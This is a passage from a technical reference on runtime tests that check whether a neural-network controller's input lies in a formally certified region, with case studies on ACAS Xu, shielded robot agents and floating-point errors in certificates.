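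*Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) describes a controller built from zonotopes that uses a similar two-stage search. A k-d tree, which splits a set of points by one coordinate at a time, finds the zonotopes closest to the current state, and an exact calculation runs only on those. If none of them contains the state, the controller uses the formula of the nearest one. A membership test built on this search would have to return "no" in that case.

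### Balls around training images

Suppose an image classifier has a certified ball around each of 50,000 training images. The images have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. A scan computes

$$50{,}000\times 3{,}072=153{,}600{,}000$$

differences for every query, and then squares and adds them. At 50 queries a second, that comes to 7.7 billion differences per second. A graphics processor can manage this, but a small embedded computer may not.

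Some shortcuts keep the answer exact. The program can abandon an image as soon as the running sum of squared pixel differences exceeds the squared radius of its ball. It can also rule out images without reading their pixels, by using their stored distances to a fixed reference image. If the query is 40 units from the reference and a training image is 30 units from it, the query and the training image are at least 10 units apart, so a ball of radius 2 around the training image can't contain the query. With 50,000 stored distances, the program may be able to eliminate most of the balls after calculating only the distance from the query to the reference.

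Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster still. It uses an index to return a few images that are probably close to the query, but it may miss the closest one. The test stays sound if the program then computes the exact distance to each candidate and accepts the query only when it is within that candidate's certified radius. If the index misses the ball that contains the query, the only harm is an unnecessary call to the fallback. Checking 100 candidates takes 307,200 differences, one five-hundredth as many as the full scan.

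The confirmation has to use the original images. Many fast indexes store compressed versions, and a distance computed from a compressed image may be too small, so the test could accept an input that lies outside the region.

When the radii differ, the ball with the nearest centre may also exclude an input that another ball contains. Suppose the braking controller had a certified ball of radius 1 around $(10,20)$ and another of radius 5 around $(14,20)$. The input $(11.5,20)$ is 1.5 from the first centre, so it lies outside that ball, but it is 2.5 from the second centre and lies inside the larger ball. A test that checked only the nearest centre would reject this input, so the program should request several candidates or keep a separate index for each range of radii.

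### The cost of finding the regions

Proving the property on a region is much harder than looking a region up. Most verifiers work on ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Fixing which units output zero makes the network a linear function, and a linear program can then determine whether the property fails for that pattern. But $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ on-off patterns. Corsi and colleagues point out that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always quickly find one or prove that none exists.

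The problem is easier when the network has few inputs, because most patterns then never occur. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. A verifier for a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units could check every piece. With six inputs, the maximum is about 1.27 billion pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that this growth is essentially unavoidable in the worst case, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even with a single hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

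Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the pieces. Many use branch and bound, which *No Soundness in the Real World* describes as repeatedly dividing the problem until a rough method that needs little computation can prove each part. This often works well, but the worst case is still possible, and an engineer can't easily predict which regions will trigger it.

Finding every safe region is harder still. Marzari and colleagues show that the task is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem. This is because adding up the sizes of all the regions would give that count. Unless P equals NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an estimate of the total size within a constant factor. For a network with two inputs and 64 hidden units, their exact count took 234 minutes. Their sampling method took 0.4 seconds, but its boxes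 have only a statistical guarantee.

Corsi and colleagues combine the two approaches. For each agent in their two-dimensional world, sampling took four to eight minutes to find candidate safe boxes. A verifier then took 1.4 to 2.3 hours to check them on a 160-processor cluster, and any box with a counterexample was moved to the unsafe list.

A sound test doesn't need a complete list of regions, so an engineer can stop proving new ones once they cover enough of the inputs that matter. But retraining the network invalidates the old proofs, so the engineer has to repeat this work each time.

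### Rounding errors at the boundary

This section has so far assumed exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide for most of these tests. Box tests are exact because they only compare stored numbers, but other tests use sums and products, which can be rounded. Suppose a polytope includes the inequality $x_1+x_2+x_3\le 0$ and the input is $(2^{24},\,1,\,-2^{24})$. The true sum is 1, so the input lies outside. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the computed sum is 0 and the test can wrongly report that the input is inside. *No Soundness in the Real World* also uses this rounding effect as an example.

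The certificate can be wrong for the same reason. A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, and the distance from an input to the point where the label changes is exactly

$$R=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

The ball of radius $R$ is therefore a certified region. But a computer calculates a rounded value $\tilde R$, which may be too large.

The 2022 attack by Jin and colleagues searches for mislabelled inputs inside such oversized balls. It moves from an image straight towards the nearest change of label, stops at distance $\tilde R$, and then tries thousands of tiny variations in the last digits. One image of a handwritten 1 had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and the attack found a changed image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labelled 0.

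The distance of the changed image was measured in two ways. One used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may round the distance down. The other used an upper bound on the true distance, so that the attack could succeed only through an error in the radius. On linear classifiers of handwritten digits, success rates reached 23.24% with the ordinary distance and 0.16% with the upper bound. On random linear classifiers, they levelled off at around 50% and 5%. A rate near 50% would be expected if rounding makes the radius too large about half the time.

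A runtime test with ordinary arithmetic is in the weaker position because it has to compute the distance itself. The gap between the two rates suggests that using careful arithmetic only in the test would remove most of the wrong answers, though the stored radii would still contain some errors.

Neural network verifiers had the problem too. Jin and colleagues found a changed image with a different label, then asked the verifier to certify a ball that reached as far as that image. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such balls for a very small network. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which combines linear programs with yes-or-no choices, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinary network with 100 hidden units. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* also reports false proofs from two verifiers, but for images whose brightness the attackers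 had adjusted first, while the attack by Jin and colleagues works on unaltered test images.

These attacks sit extremely close to the boundary, but Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small constant from every radius doesn't reliably prevent them. No fixed constant is safe in general, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations and with the size of the numbers. They constructed a linear classifier that can still be attacked after subtracting 0.1, and an example with very large inputs where the error in the radius reaches about 1,000.

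Their own remedy is outward rounding. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the interval always contains the true value. With three decimal digits, one third becomes $[0.333,\,0.334]$. The certificate then uses the lower end of the interval for $R$. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero under both distance measures.

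The membership test needs the same treatment in the opposite direction. It should accept an input only if the *upper* end of the computed distance or sum is within the limit. In the polytope example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no number between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$, so outward rounding encloses $2^{24}+1$ in the interval $[2^{24}, 2^{24}+2]$. Subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves $[0,2]$, whose upper end exceeds 0, so the test correctly returns no.

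Shrinking the region works as well if the margin comes from an error bound instead of a guess. Leaving aside numbers too large or too small for the format, the error in a computed sum $a\cdot x$ is at most about

$$n\,u\sum_{i=1}^n|a_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the relative rounding error of a single operation, $2^{-53}$ in 64-bit arithmetic and $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit. An engineer can compute the largest value this takes over the permitted inputs and lower $b$ by that amount. For 30 inputs, with all inputs and coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, the 64-bit margin is about $10^{-13}$. For 3,072 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.56, which could remove much of a region. Silva and Silvestre use a margin in their offline proof, where they tighten each inequality of the target set before a solver checks whether any state can violate it.

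Outward rounding gives an interval that contains the result of exact arithmetic, but the deployed network's rounded result can fall outside it, so a proof may not hold for that network. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of summing 512 ones, $2^{53}$ and $-2^{53}$. Adding them in that order in 64-bit arithmetic gives exactly 512, and the interval method returns 512 as both endpoints. If the computer adds $2^{53}$ first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, which is outside the interval.

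The interval method covers the deployed result if the order, precision and rounding rules are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check that a remote computer ran a network correctly, mentions software libraries that make results reproducible in this sense, but they are considerably slower and take considerable engineering effort. The membership test is easier to control because it is a short program that can run on a single processor, so its designer can fix the order of every operation.

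## Three controllers that use an exact test

Proofs and lookups are both practical when a network has few inputs, and three published designs rely on this. An aircraft system needs only a handful of numbers as input, and a simulated robot needs eight or nine. Another robot takes in whole images and written instructions, so its designers gave the final choice of action to a second, much smaller network that they could analyse.

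### An aircraft system that keeps part of its old table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in tables of about 4 gigabytes. Because that is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, puts the networks' size at about 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues tried out their verifier, Reluplex, on these networks.

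A network that imitates the table can differ from it at any input. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses the network where it provably agrees with the table and uses the table everywhere else. They considered two aircraft at the same height, so the inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds.

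The table holds values only at grid points, and the grid lines divide the input space into boxes. Let $T(B)$ be the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners of a box $B$. The property to prove is that the network never leaves this set:

$$\{f(x):x\in B\}\subseteq T(B).$$

If every corner has "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" and others "weak left", either is acceptable anywhere inside. All corners match in 87% of the boxes.

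This property makes the table the standard of correctness, which helps with certification because the authorities already recognise the table. It also let Damour and colleagues depart from usual machine-learning practice. They trained and tested their networks on the same data, the whole table, and welcomed overfitting. They measured agreement separately at short range, because high overall agreement can include poor agreement there. Beyond 10,000 feet about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that never ordered a turn would score about 95% at that range, but 15% below 5,000 feet.

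To limit the number of boxes, they fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which left three dimensions and 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate verifier, DeepPoly, checked them all in about 15 minutes. Two exact verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for between 48 and 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle, mostly those where the table's instruction is to turn.

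In flight, a check module determines whether the current state lies in a failed box, meaning one without a proof. If it does, the fallback takes over, using an extract of the old table that covers exactly those boxes. Otherwise the network chooses the advisory. The check module stores each failed box as two opposite corners, which take six 32-bit numbers, or 24 bytes, so dividing the published list sizes by 24 gives the number of failed boxes. Pagetti, a co-author, later presented the counts for four networks, and multiplying those by 24 gives the list sizes.

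| Network | Reported by | Boxes proved | Boxes failed | Size of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Damour and colleagues | about 263,400 | about 40,600 | 974 kB |
| Six hidden layers of 50 units | Damour and colleagues | about 303,800 | about 170 | 4.1 kB |
| Layers shrinking from 128 units to 16 | Damour and colleagues | about 303,800 | about 170 | 4.0 kB |
| Original | Pagetti | 254,670 | 49,330 | 1,184 kB |
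| "Corner" | Pagetti | 272,212 | 31,788 | 763 kB |
| "Deellip" | Pagetti | about 280,000 | about 24,000 | 576 kB |
| "Adversarial" | Pagetti | 286,023 | 17,977 | 431 kB |

The two sets of results roughly agree on the original network but differ by a factor of a hundred on the retrained ones. Different training alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The larger numbers are the better basis for estimating the memory a similar design would need, since they come from direct counts and are more recent.

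The list can also take up less memory than it does in either source. The boxes form a fixed grid, so one bit per box is enough to record which ones lack a proof. This takes 38 kilobytes for 304,000 boxes, however many lack one. Storing corners instead saves memory only if fewer than about one box in 190 lacks a proof. Both methods need more space for the advisories for those boxes.

The fixed speeds are a bigger problem than memory. A proof at exactly 438 and 414 feet per second covers only a zero-volume slice of the five-dimensional input space. An aircraft flying at 437 feet per second is outside it, and a strict membership test would have to reject nearly every state. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case and that the table's advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. They may be right, but the proof doesn't cover those slower speeds.

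Pagetti's talk includes the full problem, with both speeds free and about 36.8 million boxes. The "adversarial" network passed on 93.4% of them after 29 days of computation, and "Deellip" passed on 92.9% after three days. The name "Deellip" probably refers to a software library for networks whose outputs can change only slowly with the input, which would explain the faster verification. The run would have taken more than a year for the original network. The "adversarial" network failed on 2.4 million boxes, so its list of corners, at 40 bytes per box, would grow to 97 megabytes, about 30 times the size of the original networks. Storing one bit for every box, passed or failed, would take 4.6 megabytes.

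### Correct advisories can still end in a collision

The property in the hybrid design applies to each advisory separately, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advisories. The braking controller has the same weakness. At $(5,30)$ the obstacle is 5 metres away and the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s. This input lies in $R_1$, so the network provably commands braking. But at a deceleration of $8\ \text{m/s}^2$ the vehicle needs $30^2/16\approx56$ metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though the network satisfies the property at every step.

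Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such cases in the original 45 networks. They made the task as easy as they could for the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft carried out each turn instantly, and the intruder flew straight ahead at a constant speed.

The method works backwards from a near collision. It starts with all the states in which the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, divided into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set and each possible command, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on a grid of rounded states, keeps only the earlier states where they would have issued that command, and goes back another second. If a backward path reaches a point more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not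 yet active, the networks allow a complete path from a harmless start to a near collision. If every path runs out of possible earlier states before that, the version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe.

The search usually found an unsafe path in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting points on the original networks, without rounding, those runs also ended in collisions. In one, the intruder approached from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path, but the networks commanded a turn that brought it back into that path. In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from $-180°$ to $180°$.

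Random simulation would have missed many of these collisions. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height produced about 17 collisions, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the two started at different heights, there were on average 0.07 collisions per batch. The backward search found a collision in which the aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second, far above the fastest such case in 150 million simulations. The search could also prove safety, but only for the rounded system and under narrower conditions. One proof covered aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, and another covered a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

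Bak and Tran tested the networks without a fallback, so their results are not evidence against the hybrid design itself. But the hybrid's proofs establish only that each advisory matches the table, so any fatal sequence in the table would remain. The hybrid may also add new ones. In a box whose corners include both "strong left" and "strong right", a network could alternate between them every second, and the aircraft would fly nearly straight even though each advisory was allowed. Damour and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind, since their certification argument also calls for simulated flights that compare the hybrid with the full table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops that argument further for a draft aviation standard.

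A per-decision property can guarantee safety over time if someone chooses it for that purpose. Call a braking state recoverable if the vehicle can still stop, meaning $d\ge v^2/(2b)$ for a deceleration $b$. Suppose the controller acts every $T$ seconds and must brake whenever

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2b}+vT.$$

If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state and never accelerates, it stays in one. Braking keeps the difference between $d$ and the stopping distance constant. Coasting for one step reduces that difference by $vT$ metres, and the rule permits coasting only if the difference is at least that large. An engineer can prove this once, on paper, and then has to verify only that the network follows the rule at each input. The proof doesn't cover the state $(5,30)$ because it isn't recoverable.

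Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer do this systematically in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They start from a proof that a whole set of permitted actions keeps a physical system safe indefinitely, and use it to derive the property that a verifier must establish for the network. Such proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber (2025) extends them to errors in sensing, actuation and computation.

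### A shield that runs only where it may be needed

Verification-guided shielding, by Corsi, Amir and colleagues, divides the input space into parts that have a proof and parts that don't. Its main test is Particle World, the simple two-dimensional world with the five selected agents.

An agent in Particle World receives eight numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, its own position, and the position of its target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units and gives one output per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the largest output, by a distance of 0.055 times that output. With outputs of 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, for example, it moves up by $0.8\times0.055=0.044$. The property is that the step must not be longer than the measured distance in that direction, so this move violates it if an obstacle is 0.03 above the agent.

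The fallback is a shield, a program that checks and corrects the agent's actions. It is generated from rules in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "never collide" over a whole sequence of steps. Running the shield at every step made an episode 31 to 40 times slower than with the network alone, although the shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore wanted to call it only where the network might fail.

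They find those places by first proposing safe boxes with ε-ProVe, a sampling method from Marzari and colleagues, and then checking the boxes with Marabou, a verifier. They don't need to recheck boxes already known to contain a failure.

Corsi and colleagues typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if its output beat the others by a set margin, which weakens the proofs slightly. A box can pass even though the agent would take a harmful action somewhere inside it, if that action's output wins by less than the margin. For a safety argument, the property would have to count a wrong action as a violation whenever its output beats the others, however narrowly.

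A clustering program then shortened the list of roughly 60,000 unsafe regions by joining neighbours into larger ones, which took between 12 seconds and 4 minutes per agent. The researchers also tried using a logic solver to turn the list into a shorter formula, but evaluating the formula was slightly slower than searching the list, and they left this step out of the final measurements.

| Agent | Slowdown, shield always on | Actions replaced | Steps with the shield on, guided version | Slowdown, guided version |
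|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40.0 times | 9.6% | 28.6% | 14.1 times |
| 66 | 32.5 times | 5.6% | 32.4% | 13.1 times |
| 239 | 36.3 times | 5.3% | 44.5% | 21.5 times |
| 251 | 31.1 times | 11.0% | 37.6% | 13.2 times |
| 258 | 35.5 times | 10.9% | 33.8% | 13.9 times |

The guided version saves between 41 and 65% of the time. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the shield itself. If agent 12 runs the full shield on 28.6% of its steps, its slowdown should be about $1+0.286\times39\approx12.2$. The measured slowdown is 14.1, so the lookup takes about as long as two network runs per step. The same calculation for the other agents gives between one and five network runs per step. These estimates are rough because the number of steps in an episode also varies.

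The shield was on far more often than needed. For agent 239 it ran on 44.5% of the steps, but an always-on shield replaced only 5.3% of that agent's actions. Part of the excess comes from the clustering, which puts safe inputs on the unsafe list. The rest is partly unavoidable with boxes, since a single bad input puts a whole box on the list.

The second benchmark, Mapless Navigation, is closer to a real robot. Its network receives seven distance readings, 30 degrees apart, and the relative position of the target. It sets a forward speed and a turning speed at the same time. The always-on shield slowed the controller by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8, and the guided version by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. One agent needed the shield on 1.3% of its steps and another on 61.7%.

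These savings come with a weaker guarantee. Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier for this benchmark to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone, so the regions are only statistically safe. The rules also can't prevent every collision. At a distance of one metre, neighbouring readings measure points about half a metre apart, so a narrower obstacle between them can go undetected.

### Storing the failed regions reverses the safe direction

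Both designs store the regions where a proof is missing, for practical reasons. In the aircraft system, 6 to 16% of the boxes fail by Pagetti's count, so the list of failures is shorter than the list of successes, and the fallback needs the list of failures anyway. But storing failures instead of successes affects which changes an engineer can safely make to the list.

Let $D$ be the domain that the verifier divided into regions, and let $U$ be the union of the stored failures. The system runs the network on inputs that lie in $D$ but not in $U$, so the accepted set is

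$$A=D\setminus U.$$

For $A$ to be safe, $U$ must contain every input in $D$ on which the property fails. Enlarging $U$ only removes inputs from $A$, so the clustering in verification-guided shielding can be crude. Shrinking $U$ may add an input to $A$ on which the property fails. A list of certified regions, however, can be safely shrunk but not enlarged. The same clustering program, applied to certified regions, would produce something like the enclosing box $[0,60]\times[10,30]$, which accepts $(23,17)$ without a proof.

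If the domain $D$ in the braking example is that enclosing box, the single failed box is $[20,60]\times[10,20]$. Rounding its upper speed limit up to 21 m/s sends a few provable inputs to the fallback, but raising its lower distance limit to 21 metres admits $(20.5,15)$, which has no proof. An allowance for sensor error must likewise widen a failed box, although it narrows a certified one.

The two kinds of test also differ on the input $(50,5)$. It lies in neither certified box, so a test for certified regions already rejects it. It isn't in the failed box either, because its speed is below 10 m/s, outside the range the verifier checked. A program that searches only the list of failures therefore finds no match and runs the network. That program needs a separate first step that rejects every input outside $D$.

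| | List of certified regions | List of failed regions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe way to simplify the list | shrink regions | enlarge regions |
| Input outside the verified domain | goes to the fallback | goes to the network unless a separate check stops it |
| Entry lost or damaged | may cause an unnecessary fallback | may cause a false acceptance |

Damage in the last row can also enlarge or move a certified region. But a truncated file or an interrupted update usually produces a missing entry, which is harmless in one list but dangerous in the other.

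When a sensor driver divides zero by zero, standard floating-point arithmetic produces NaN ("not a number"), for which every comparison such as $x\ge20$ or $x\le60$ is false. A NaN therefore lies in no certified region and in no failed region. If the controller uses a list of failures, whether it stops a NaN depends on how the programmer wrote the domain check. "Accept if $0\le d$ and $d\le60$" stops a NaN, whereas "reject if $d<0$ or $d>60$" lets it pass, although the two checks are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

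### A small safety module behind a foundation model

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions needs a model far too large for any verifier to check. In FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a 2026 design by Corsi and colleagues, a large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, the context vector $z$. A small safety module with two layers of 32 units then receives $z$ and a few direct measurements $s$, such as distances from a laser scanner (lidar), and chooses the action.

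The rules refer only to $s$ and the action. In the simplest test, a square playground, the module must never choose "right" in the 10% of the square nearest the right-hand edge. An indoor robot must not drive forward when its scanner measures less than 0.2 metres of clear space ahead, and an outdoor four-legged robot must not walk outwards within 2 metres of the boundary. Each rule has to hold for every possible $z$, so it still applies if the large model misinterprets the instruction or detects an object that isn't there, although the robot may then head for the wrong target.

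"Every possible $z$" has to be a bounded set, or ε-ProVe could not divide it into boxes. FEARL ensures this with the last operation in the controller, which passes each raw number $u_i$ through the hyperbolic tangent:

$$z_i=\tanh(u_i)=\frac{e^{u_i}-e^{-u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{-u_i}}.$$

Both exponentials are positive, so their difference is always smaller in magnitude than their sum, and $z_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ whatever the controller has computed. On a computer, $z_i$ can round to exactly 1 when $u_i$ is large, but 1 is still in the closed interval. If a certified region spans $[-1,1]$ in all the context coordinates, $z$ is always within its bounds, and the membership test only has to check $s$. The exception is again a NaN, since its hyperbolic tangent is also NaN.

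If a region is narrower than the full width in some context coordinate, the program must compare that coordinate. There can't be many such comparisons, because ε-ProVe could make at most 20 cuts on the way to any region. The playground's module has 2 position inputs and 64 context inputs, so every region keeps its full width in at least 46 of the 66 inputs.

Cheng and colleagues faced a similar problem with the Audi network, where a proof about the later layers assumed that internal values stayed inside a polytope. Nothing forced the values to stay there, so they needed a runtime monitor. FEARL doesn't need one because the hyperbolic tangent keeps every context vector inside the cube. However, FEARL's rules must hold across the whole cube, including for context vectors that the controller would never produce, whereas the Audi polytope followed the training data closely. The design also can't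 support safety rules that depend on the image, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a robot that shouldn't put a glass near the edge of a table.

They tested four combinations of task and controller in simulation. One of the indoor controllers builds on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Inputs, $s$ + $z$ | Volume certified | Time offline | Violations without → with shield | Success without → with shield | Actions replaced |
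|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 + 64 | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 + 12 | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 + 16 | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 3 + 128 | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 0.74% |

The shield prevented all violations in these runs and rarely intervened. Even so, with SmolVLA the success rate fell by 12 percentage points when the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An indoor episode can last 500 steps, so this rate means up to five or six replacements per episode, perhaps enough to leave the robot turning back and forth in front of an obstacle until time runs out.

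"Certified" also has a weaker sense in FEARL than elsewhere in this reference, because ε-ProVe does all the work and no verifier checks its boxes afterwards. The target is that, with a confidence of 99.99%, the rules fail on at most a fraction $\rho=0.5\%$ of the certified volume. Corsi and colleagues derive a bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

$$\text{violation rate}\le\rho\,\bar d\,\mu,$$

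where $\mu$ is the certified share of the input volume and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot's inputs concentrate in one place. If they were spread evenly, $\bar d$ would be 1, and the bound for the indoor robot with the custom controller would be $0.005\times0.789\approx0.4\%$.

Real inputs are never spread evenly. Suppose each of the robot's 11 distance readings always stays in the lower half of its range. Then all its inputs fall into $1/2^{11}$ of the volume, $\bar d$ is at least 2,048, and the bound is about 8, which excludes nothing because a violation rate can't exceed 1. The zeros in the table are good experimental evidence, but they don't follow from the certificate.

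### The trial on a physical robot

The last test ran the indoor design on a real Stretch 2, a wheeled robot from Hello Robot, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version had no overhead camera and navigated using a written instruction, a position tracker and its scanner. ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the input volume. Nobody retrained the module or repeated the analysis for the real hardware.

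In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its target 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the target equally often but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%). The shield intervened in 7.8% of the steps. When the tracker once reported a wrong position, the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because the safety rules are designed to depend only on the scanner. Having no collisions in 18 episodes is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

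The statistical guarantee is weaker here than in simulation. To save time, Corsi and colleagues drew 100 points per box instead of 3,500, and they report a confidence of 97.6% for the same $\rho$ of 0.5%. Those numbers don't fit the usual calculation, because a box that is bad on 0.5% of its volume passes a test of 100 random points with a probability of $0.995^{100}\approx0.61$. That gives a confidence of 39%, even for a single box. With 100 points, $\rho$ would have to be about 3.7% to give a confidence of 97.6%.

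How the scanner's data is processed before it reaches the module matters as much as the certificate. The scanner takes 1,080 readings in a full circle, and a program reduces the front half to 11 values, 18 degrees apart. It averages each value over neighbouring beams and over the last three to five scans, then caps it at 3 metres. The cap is harmless because the rules concern only distances below 0.2 metres. Averaging over scans, however, makes an approaching obstacle seem farther away than it is. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 m/s, with five scans taken a tenth of a second apart, the error is about 5 centimetres, a quarter of the 0.2-metre threshold.

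If a beam returns no valid reading, the program enters the maximum of 3 metres. Every input then lies inside the verified domain, so the domain check can never fail, but a missing measurement looks the same as open space. A shiny or transparent obstacle that reflects no light back to the scanner could produce this reading, and the module and the shield would both treat the way ahead as clear. Entering 0 instead would be more cautious, but it would stop the robot whenever a reading was missing.

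The rules also leave a gap. The rule for obstacles straight ahead applies only when all three middle values are below 0.2 metres. At that distance the three beams span about 12 centimetres, so a table leg could block only the middle one, and driving forward into it would not break any rule.

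## What a region test adds to checking the output directly

The indoor robot's rule against driving forward depends only on its scanner readings and its chosen action, and the robot has both before it moves. A program could run the safety module, check the action and replace it if it breaks the rule. This takes a few comparisons and requires no verifier or certified regions. The same kind of check works for any property of a single input and its output that a program can evaluate. For these properties, a region test is worth the extra work only if it offers something that the output check doesn't.

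### The case for checking the output

A program that runs the network and checks the output accepts exactly the set $P$ of inputs on which the property holds. The region test accepts only $C$, the part of $P$ covered by a proof. In the braking example, no proof covers $(23,17)$, so the region test sends it to the fallback. An output check runs the network on that input and accepts it if the command is to brake.

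The output check also avoids several weaknesses of the proof-based argument. It examines the command the deployed program produced, so rounding inside the network or a bug in a verifier can't cause a false acceptance. Engineers can use a network of any size and retrain it without repeating any proofs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) connects this idea to research on certifying computation, in which a small verified program checks a complicated algorithm's outputs so that the algorithm itself doesn't have to be verified.

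Some properties make even the network redundant inside a certified region. The braking controller provably brakes everywhere in $R_1$ and $R_2$, so a program could brake whenever the region test returns yes, without running the network. The network is useful inside a certified region only if the property allows more than one output.

### Replies for controllers

A region test saves time over checking the output directly only when the proved property takes long to check for one output, and such a property is usually much harder still to prove for a whole region. In Particle World, the shield slowed the agents by a factor of more than 30, and the region lookup let them skip it on over half of their steps. But the proof for those regions establishes only that a single step is shorter than the measured distance. A program can check that directly with one multiplication and one comparison, and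 this check would justify skipping the shield just as well.

The region test has a timing advantage because it can run before the network. Suppose a controller has 20 milliseconds per step, the network takes 12 and the fallback takes 10. With an output check, the fallback starts after 12 milliseconds and misses the deadline by 2. A region test that rejects the input immediately leaves the fallback enough time. A second processor that runs the fallback in parallel would remove this advantage.

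The check may also need a reference too large to store. But for the hybrid ACAS Xu design, it doesn't need the full 4-gigabyte table that the network is meant to replace, because the property only requires the advisory to be one that the table gives at a corner of the current box. With five possible advisories, five bits per box can record the permitted ones. That takes 190 kilobytes for 304,000 boxes, compared with 38 kilobytes for a map that marks each box as proved or not. The region test therefore needs one-fifth of the storage, a much smaller reduction than if the check needed the full table. In most boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the five bits determine the advisory without the network.

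A direct output check can handle sensor error without a region test, even though the true state may differ from the reading. If the distance in Particle World can be off by a known amount, the program can subtract that amount before comparing the distance with the step. In general, it can accept an output only if that output is acceptable in every state compatible with the reading. It doesn't need to consider how the network would have responded to other readings, because the network received only this one.

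Safety over time is harder to check from a single output, because an action that is permitted now may lead to a state from which no action is safe. An output check also has to approve each action separately. A region test can cover the whole run if a verifier has proved that a safe set of states is invariant under the network, meaning that the network's action in any state of the set leads to a state in the set. Provided the model of the vehicle is right, the run then stays safe if the test shows that the starting state is in the set.

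The check can also cover the next state, though. Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at $8\ \text{m/s}^2$ and acts every half second. It needs $20^2/16=25$ metres to stop. If the network commands it to coast, it will be only 20 metres from the obstacle at the next decision. The program can compute this next state, find that it isn't recoverable and brake now. This is a membership test, but the set contains the states from which the *fallback* can stop the vehicle, so the test requires no proof about the network. An invariant set for the network adds a guarantee that the fallback will never be needed.

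When such a proof is infeasible in advance, a monitor can do part of it while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for neural networks that serve as control barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones. The monitor verifies the function's conditions over a limited period ahead, without knowing the controller's later commands. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation.

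Regions also show, before deployment, where the fallback may be needed. If the proved boxes cover every state in some operating range, the system will never call the fallback there, and the designer has to build a fallback only for the remaining boxes. With only an output check, the fallback has to be ready everywhere. This seems to be the strongest reason to certify regions for a controller whose outputs a program can check. Predicting how often the check will reject is a weak reason on its own, because an engineer can estimate that by running the network on recorded inputs.

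### A ball around a labelled image already gives the label
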